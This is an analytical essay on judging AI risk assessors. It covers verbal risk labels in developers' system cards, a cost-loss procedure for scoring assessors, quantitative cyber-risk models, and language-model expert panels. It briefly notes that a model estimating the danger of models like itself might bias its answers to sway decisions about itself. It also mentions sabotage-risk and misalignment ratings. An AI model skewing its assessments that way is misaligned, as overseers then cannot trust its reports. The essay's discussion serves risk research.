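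According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the laws of California, New York and the European Union generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that will require developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor will check whether the developer complied with the law. A company could still underestimate a danger by a factor of ten even if it followed its published procedures exactly.

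Reviewing an assessor's reasoning is also different from ranking its assessments. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim. But a weak argument can have a true conclusion, and METR's verdict is not an estimate of the risk. To compare the value of METR's and Anthropic's advice, a user would need a probability from each.

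*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate AI risks and who should do it. The paper covers who should build risk models and who should audit them, but it doesn't rank assessors by the value of their advice.

### One label for different risks

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the risk that Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic later described the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in almost the same words. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) again rated the risk "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) rated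 it "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

By Anthropic's own account, the risk rose while the label stayed the same. Suppose that "very low" covers everything from 0.01% to 1%. A user with a 5% decision threshold can safely wait, but one with a 0.1% threshold can't tell what to do, because the risk could rise from 0.02% to 0.5% without changing the label.

The comparisons between models do provide some information, because they rank the models by risk, much as Carla's forecasts ranked days by their chance of a storm even though her probabilities were far too low. Carla's listeners could use a record of storms to correct her probabilities, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to use in correcting Anthropic's labels.

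Some ratings also depend on earlier ones. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it considered the model no more capable than Mythos Preview. The rating for Opus 5 similarly relies on one for an earlier model, Fable 5. If all these models prove harmless, that will be weaker evidence of Anthropic's skill than if it had judged each one independently.

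In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that predictions using words such as "significantly" are hard to prove wrong. If an assessor instead predicts that AI will multiply the damage from some type of crime by ten, anyone can check the crime figures a few years later. They cite an aviation standard as an example of a threshold precise enough to enforce. The US regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

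### What "cannot rule out" means

OpenAI has used a different kind of statement, saying that it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. A company can use it to justify extra safeguards without claiming that the danger is likely. Taken literally, the phrase applies to every model, since nobody can rule anything out completely. In practice, there must be some probability above which the company adds safeguards, but readers can't tell from the phrase what that probability is.

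If the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent a loss of $2 billion, the company should use them when the probability of that loss is above 1%. Nearly all the models just above that threshold would prove harmless, but this wouldn't show that the company had been too cautious. To judge the company's skill, a user would also need to know which models it assessed without saying "cannot rule out".

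Two assessors who both believe that a risk is 1% may describe it differently, one calling it "very low" and the other saying they "cannot rule it out". The phrases can also refer to different things. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, and a 1% chance that this ability, if it exists, would lead to a catastrophe. The developer can't rule out the ability, but could still call the 0.5% risk of catastrophe very low. Murray and colleagues criticise current company frameworks for setting limits on what models can do without measuring how much harm is likely to follow.

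### Did the incidents of 2026 prove earlier ratings wrong?

Anthropic published a new risk report on August 14, 2026, three weeks after the Opus 5 card. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

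The July rating was about catastrophes, so incidents that fall short of catastrophe are only indirect evidence about whether it was right. Suppose "very low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and "low" means 1%, and an observer was 90% sure before the incidents that the right rating was "very low" rather than "low". Suppose also that such incidents had a 10% chance of happening if the risk was very low and a 30% chance if it was low. The incidents should then reduce her confidence in "very low" to 75% and raise her overall estimate of the risk from 0.19% to 0.33%. This is a real increase, but it doesn't show that the July rating was unreasonable.

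The result depends on the 10% and 30% probabilities. Nobody can estimate these fairly after an incident, because people who know that something happened tend to think it was always likely. Assessors would therefore have to state in advance how probable such incidents were under each rating.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also says that Anthropic revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after finding a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests.

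To judge an earlier rating fairly, we would need to know how likely its assessors thought such a failure was. Suppose they put the risk at 0.1% with working filters and 1% without them, and allowed a 5% chance that the filters would fail unnoticed. Their overall estimate should have been 0.145%. The gap means that the risk during those months was 1%, but 0.145% may still have been a good estimate beforehand. An assessor who had simply assumed the filters worked would deserve more blame, even if both assessors had written "very low".

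### A procedure for ranking assessors

The following procedure is an original proposal that applies the cost-loss model to AI releases. It has not been tested on real assessors.

1. Choose one decision, such as whether to release a model now or spend three months adding a particular safeguard. An assessor who is good at advising on this may be poor at advising on whether to train a larger model.
2. Estimate the cost of a needless delay and the cost of releasing a dangerous model, and list who bears each. If people disagree, use a range that includes every serious estimate.
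3. Define the harm so that strangers would agree on whether it happened, and set a deadline. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.
4. Ask every assessor for two probabilities before the decision, one for the harm if the company releases the model now and one for the harm if it adds the safeguard first. The difference between them shows how much of the danger the assessor expects the safeguard to remove.
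5. Score all the assessors on the same cases by their average regret over the agreed range of costs.
6. Report how much the ranking could change by luck, and the cost ratio at which the leader changes.

Catastrophes are too rare to provide enough outcomes, so the harm in step 3 would have to be something more common. The Illinois law may help, because it requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). If scorers could see these reports, they could ask assessors to forecast how many incidents each model would cause. An assessor who is good at forecasting such incidents might still be bad at forecasting catastrophes.

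Delayed and withheld models would leave gaps in the record, as repaired boilers did in the earlier example. An independent team could fill these gaps by testing every model, including those the company held back, for the same dangerous behaviour. The team should not know what any assessor said.

If an assessor refuses to state a probability, the user can instead score the recommendation to "release" or "delay". That lets the user compare assessors at one threshold, but it doesn't show how each would have advised somebody with different costs.

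### Two assessors and forty releases

Suppose two assessors, P and Q, advise on the same 40 model releases, and four of the models are dangerous. P recommends delaying two models, both dangerous. Q recommends delaying twelve, including all four dangerous ones. The last three columns give the total cost of errors, counting one needless delay as 1.

| Policy | Share correct | Needless delays | Misses | Cost if a miss costs 2 | Cost if a miss costs 4 | Cost if a miss costs 50 |
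|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow P | 95% | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 100 |
| Follow Q | 80% | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Release everything | 90% | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 200 |
| Delay everything | 10% | 36 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Q is right less often than a company that releases everything without looking. Yet Q is worth more than P whenever a miss is more than four times as bad as a needless delay, because Q's eight needless delays then do less harm than P's two misses. Q is therefore the better adviser for anyone whose decision threshold is a probability below 20%.

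If everyone agrees that a miss is between 10 and 100 times as bad as a needless delay, Q ranks above P over the whole range, so they don't need to agree on an exact ratio. If the agreed range is 2 to 20, the thresholds run from 33% down to 4.8%, and the ranking changes within that range. If each threshold gets equal weight and the loss from a dangerous release is set to 1, P and Q are practically tied, with average regret over the 40 releases of 1.62 for P and 1.52 for Q.

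Four dangerous models are also very few. Suppose that Q had no insight at all beyond P's, and simply copied P's two warnings and added ten more at random. The ten would include both of the remaining dangerous models with a probability of

(10 × 9)/(38 × 37) = 6.4%.

Q's success could therefore be luck, though it probably isn't. One more case could also change the result substantially. If P caught one more dangerous model that Q missed, Q would be worth more than P only if a miss were over eight times as bad as a needless delay.

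### Models that calculate the risk

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to replace verbal ratings with calculations. Its method starts by dividing a danger into scenarios, such as a criminal group using ransomware to lock a small company's files. For each scenario it estimates

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The researchers first use crime statistics and case studies to estimate the damage without AI. They then ask experts how each factor in that estimate would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability, defined by the hardest task it can solve on a standard test of hacking skills. Finally, they draw thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiply them to get a distribution of possible damage.

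For example, 100 groups that each make 5 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success would do $10 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the annual damage would be about five times as large, at about $51 million. Modest errors in estimating each factor can compound in the same way.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to help, and the nine who agreed spent weeks on just one scenario. Each had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities. One estimated that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its level without AI, which suggests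 that this expert had overlooked the starting figure.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts. On the scenario the human experts had also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the full calculation, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

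A difference of that size can change a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and prevents half of the extra damage from AI. If the human panel estimates the extra damage at $40 million, the safeguard is worth $20 million and the company should buy it. If the simulated panel estimates $4 million, the safeguard is worth only $2 million, less than its cost.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the modelled damage. In the other two, it appeared to reduce the damage, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates and so left out the rare, very costly attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but hope that publishing the numbers will help experts pinpoint their disagreements.

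### Can language models stand in for experts?

Panels of experts are slow and expensive. In the Delphi method, which the RAND research institute developed in the 1950s, experts make estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons and then revise their estimates. Three rounds usually take three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts and the person who summarises their views with language models.

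Because nobody can observe the true answer to most risk questions, the researchers began with questions that had known answers. They took published scores of AI systems on three tests of hacking ability, hid one score at a time, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the rest. For panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average of the other scores.

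These results show that the panels can estimate ordinary success rates well when they have similar cases to compare, but not that they can estimate small risks. An average error of 5 percentage points is fine if the answer is 40%, but a user with a 1% threshold needs to know whether a risk is 0.1% or 3%. The simulated experts were also overconfident. The ranges they called plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

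Lorenz and Fritz also compared the simulated panels with two groups of human experts from an earlier study, who had estimated how likely an attacker would be to create working malware with help from AI. The two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel was within 5.0 points of one group, much closer than the other human group was, while the panel based on Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points away from that same group. These comparisons can't show which human group was right.

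Agreement within a simulated panel is weak evidence too. In a study of ransomware, different personas using the same language model gave estimates that differed by only 2.4 points at first and 0.5 after they read the summary. Switching to a different language model changed the estimates by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after the summary. Five simulated experts who agree may therefore be closer to one opinion than to five, and a user would learn more by running the panel again with another model.

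One advantage of a simulated panel is that researchers can easily question it again. For one question about ransom payments, the briefing gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average amount those victims pay ($550,000). The researchers wanted the second figure, but most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz noticed this in the experts' written reasons, reworded the question and got estimates much closer to the human ones. Human panels can misread a question in the same way, but reconvening them is rarely practical.

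Jackson and colleagues point out another problem with using language models to judge how dangerous language models are. A model capable enough to recognise that its answers would affect decisions about systems like itself might give biased estimates. Officials may also trust a simulated expert less than a human one, even if both are equally accurate.

### Checking a risk model without a catastrophe

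Flood modelers can compare their models with flood records. Jackson and colleagues explain that AI risk models lack such a test because only a catastrophe could confirm them, and their purpose is to help prevent one. The workshop participants did not solve this problem, but they suggested ways to check parts of a model.

The most direct way to check an estimate in a risk model is an experiment. For example, researchers can give novice hackers access to an AI model, measure how much it improves their performance, and compare the result with the estimate. Modellers can also change each input to see whether the conclusion changes. If a safeguard is worth buying whether there are 50 attackers or 500, they don't need to settle the exact number. But a conclusion can pass all these tests and still be wrong if the risk model leaves something out.

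Risk assessments often fail to account for the fact that an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Suppose an attack has four steps and the AI has a 50% chance of being able to do each. Its chance of completing the attack is about 6% if those chances are independent, but 50% if the same skill determines all four. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence. SaferAI's risk models partly avoid this error by using estimates of the chance of each step given success in the one before it.

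Risk models also cover only the scenarios that somebody thought of, so workshop participants warned that many may give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound above the user's threshold can justify a precaution, but one below it can't justify waiting, since the missing scenarios might make up the difference. A user who most fears missing a real risk should be especially careful with a low total.

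The workshop paper suggests using several models and argues that their agreement about which safeguards help most may matter more than accurate estimates of damage. That is reasonable for a company that has already decided how much to spend on safety. But a company deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know whether the risk exceeds its threshold, and two models can disagree about that even when they agree on the best safeguard.

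### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from physics and thousands of small impacts. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither similar past events nor a reliable theory to work from. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard the estimates as guesses, and cite the very wide range of answers in the 2022 tournament as evidence.

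Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record can't show whose guesses are best. Suppose forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%, so she exaggerates the rarest risks. They calculate that, if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F gets the better log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

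These numbers are so large mainly because Narayanan and Kapoor give F and G different questions, and luck on ordinary events then hides the small difference between them. If both answer the same questions, that luck cancels out, and around 100,000 questions are enough under either score. F and G agree on nearly all of those. If they answered only questions about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Exaggeration of small risks can therefore be detected in principle. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about extinction, because no one has a thousand comparable cases.

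They also suspect that the usual scores encourage inflated estimates, since a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty under the log score. But a proper score rewards an uncertain forecaster for stating the average of the probabilities she considers possible. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, she should say about 1%. A user who has to act before anyone learns which is right should use the same figure, so the estimate doesn't mislead him.

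The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government that ignores the estimates must still decide whether to take precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion. Refusing it makes sense only if the chance of the loss is below 0.1%, or if the precaution wouldn't work or has drawbacks that the $1 billion leaves out. A government that refuses because the estimates are unreliable acts as though one of these were true. A reader who commented on the essay similarly argued that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary.

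Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. In the cost-loss model, this amounts to counting the loss of freedom as part of the precaution's cost, which raises the probability of disaster needed to justify the precaution. They also believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If so, no probability of disaster would justify the restrictions, however reliable the estimate.

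Their alternative is for governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The last condition is very strict, because it rules out any precaution that is justified only when the danger is real, such as fire insurance. A weaker condition would be that the precaution is justified even at the lowest credible estimate of the risk. If credible estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, a precaution that is justified when the risk is above 0.005% passes, and one that is justified only when the risk is above 20% isn't worth taking on any of the estimates. The unreliability of the estimates matters for the precautions in between, which include many of the most controversial ones.

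Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their objection. They accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and they see a role in policy for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. Ranking assessors by how well they predict reportable incidents would not require anyone to estimate the chance of extinction.

### Who pays for each kind of error

A developer loses money when it delays a release, but most of the harm from a dangerous model may fall on other people. The next table compares P and Q again, using invented costs in millions of dollars. The cost of a miss is the extra cost of releasing the dangerous model instead of delaying it.

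| | Developer | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needless delay | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| One miss | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Following P (2 misses) | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| Following Q (8 needless delays) | 80 | 80 | 160 |

A miss is only twice as bad as a needless delay for the developer but 50 times as bad for everyone together, so P is the better adviser for the developer and Q is far better for everyone. A developer that chose its assessor by its own costs would save $40 million by hiring P and cost the public an extra $1,880 million. It wouldn't have to ask anybody to lie, since P may report honestly but be slow to warn.

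The law could change the developer's choice by making it pay for more of the harm. In this example, the developer would do better with Q once a miss costs it more than $40 million. The Illinois penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and they apply to breaches of the act, not to harm. Even if every miss led to a $3 million fine, the developer would still prefer P.

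Greater liability may also make assessors less willing to write down what they fear, because a stated probability could become evidence against the company in court. Workshop participants suggested legally protecting people who disclose a risk in good faith before anyone has fixed it. They also said an organisation should not audit a developer to which it sells other services. Jackson and colleagues list randomly assigning evaluators to developers as one idea for research, which would prevent a developer from choosing an assessor like P.

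The public doesn't agree on the costs either. Someone who hopes a new model will speed up medical research may think a delay costs far more than $10 million, while someone who would never use it may think a delay costs nothing. They don't have to fully agree on the costs to choose between P and Q. People who think a miss is 10 times as bad as a needless delay and people who think it is 100 times as bad should both choose Q. Only those who put the ratio below four have a reason to prefer P, so the debate can focus on whether they have counted a cost of delay that the others missed.
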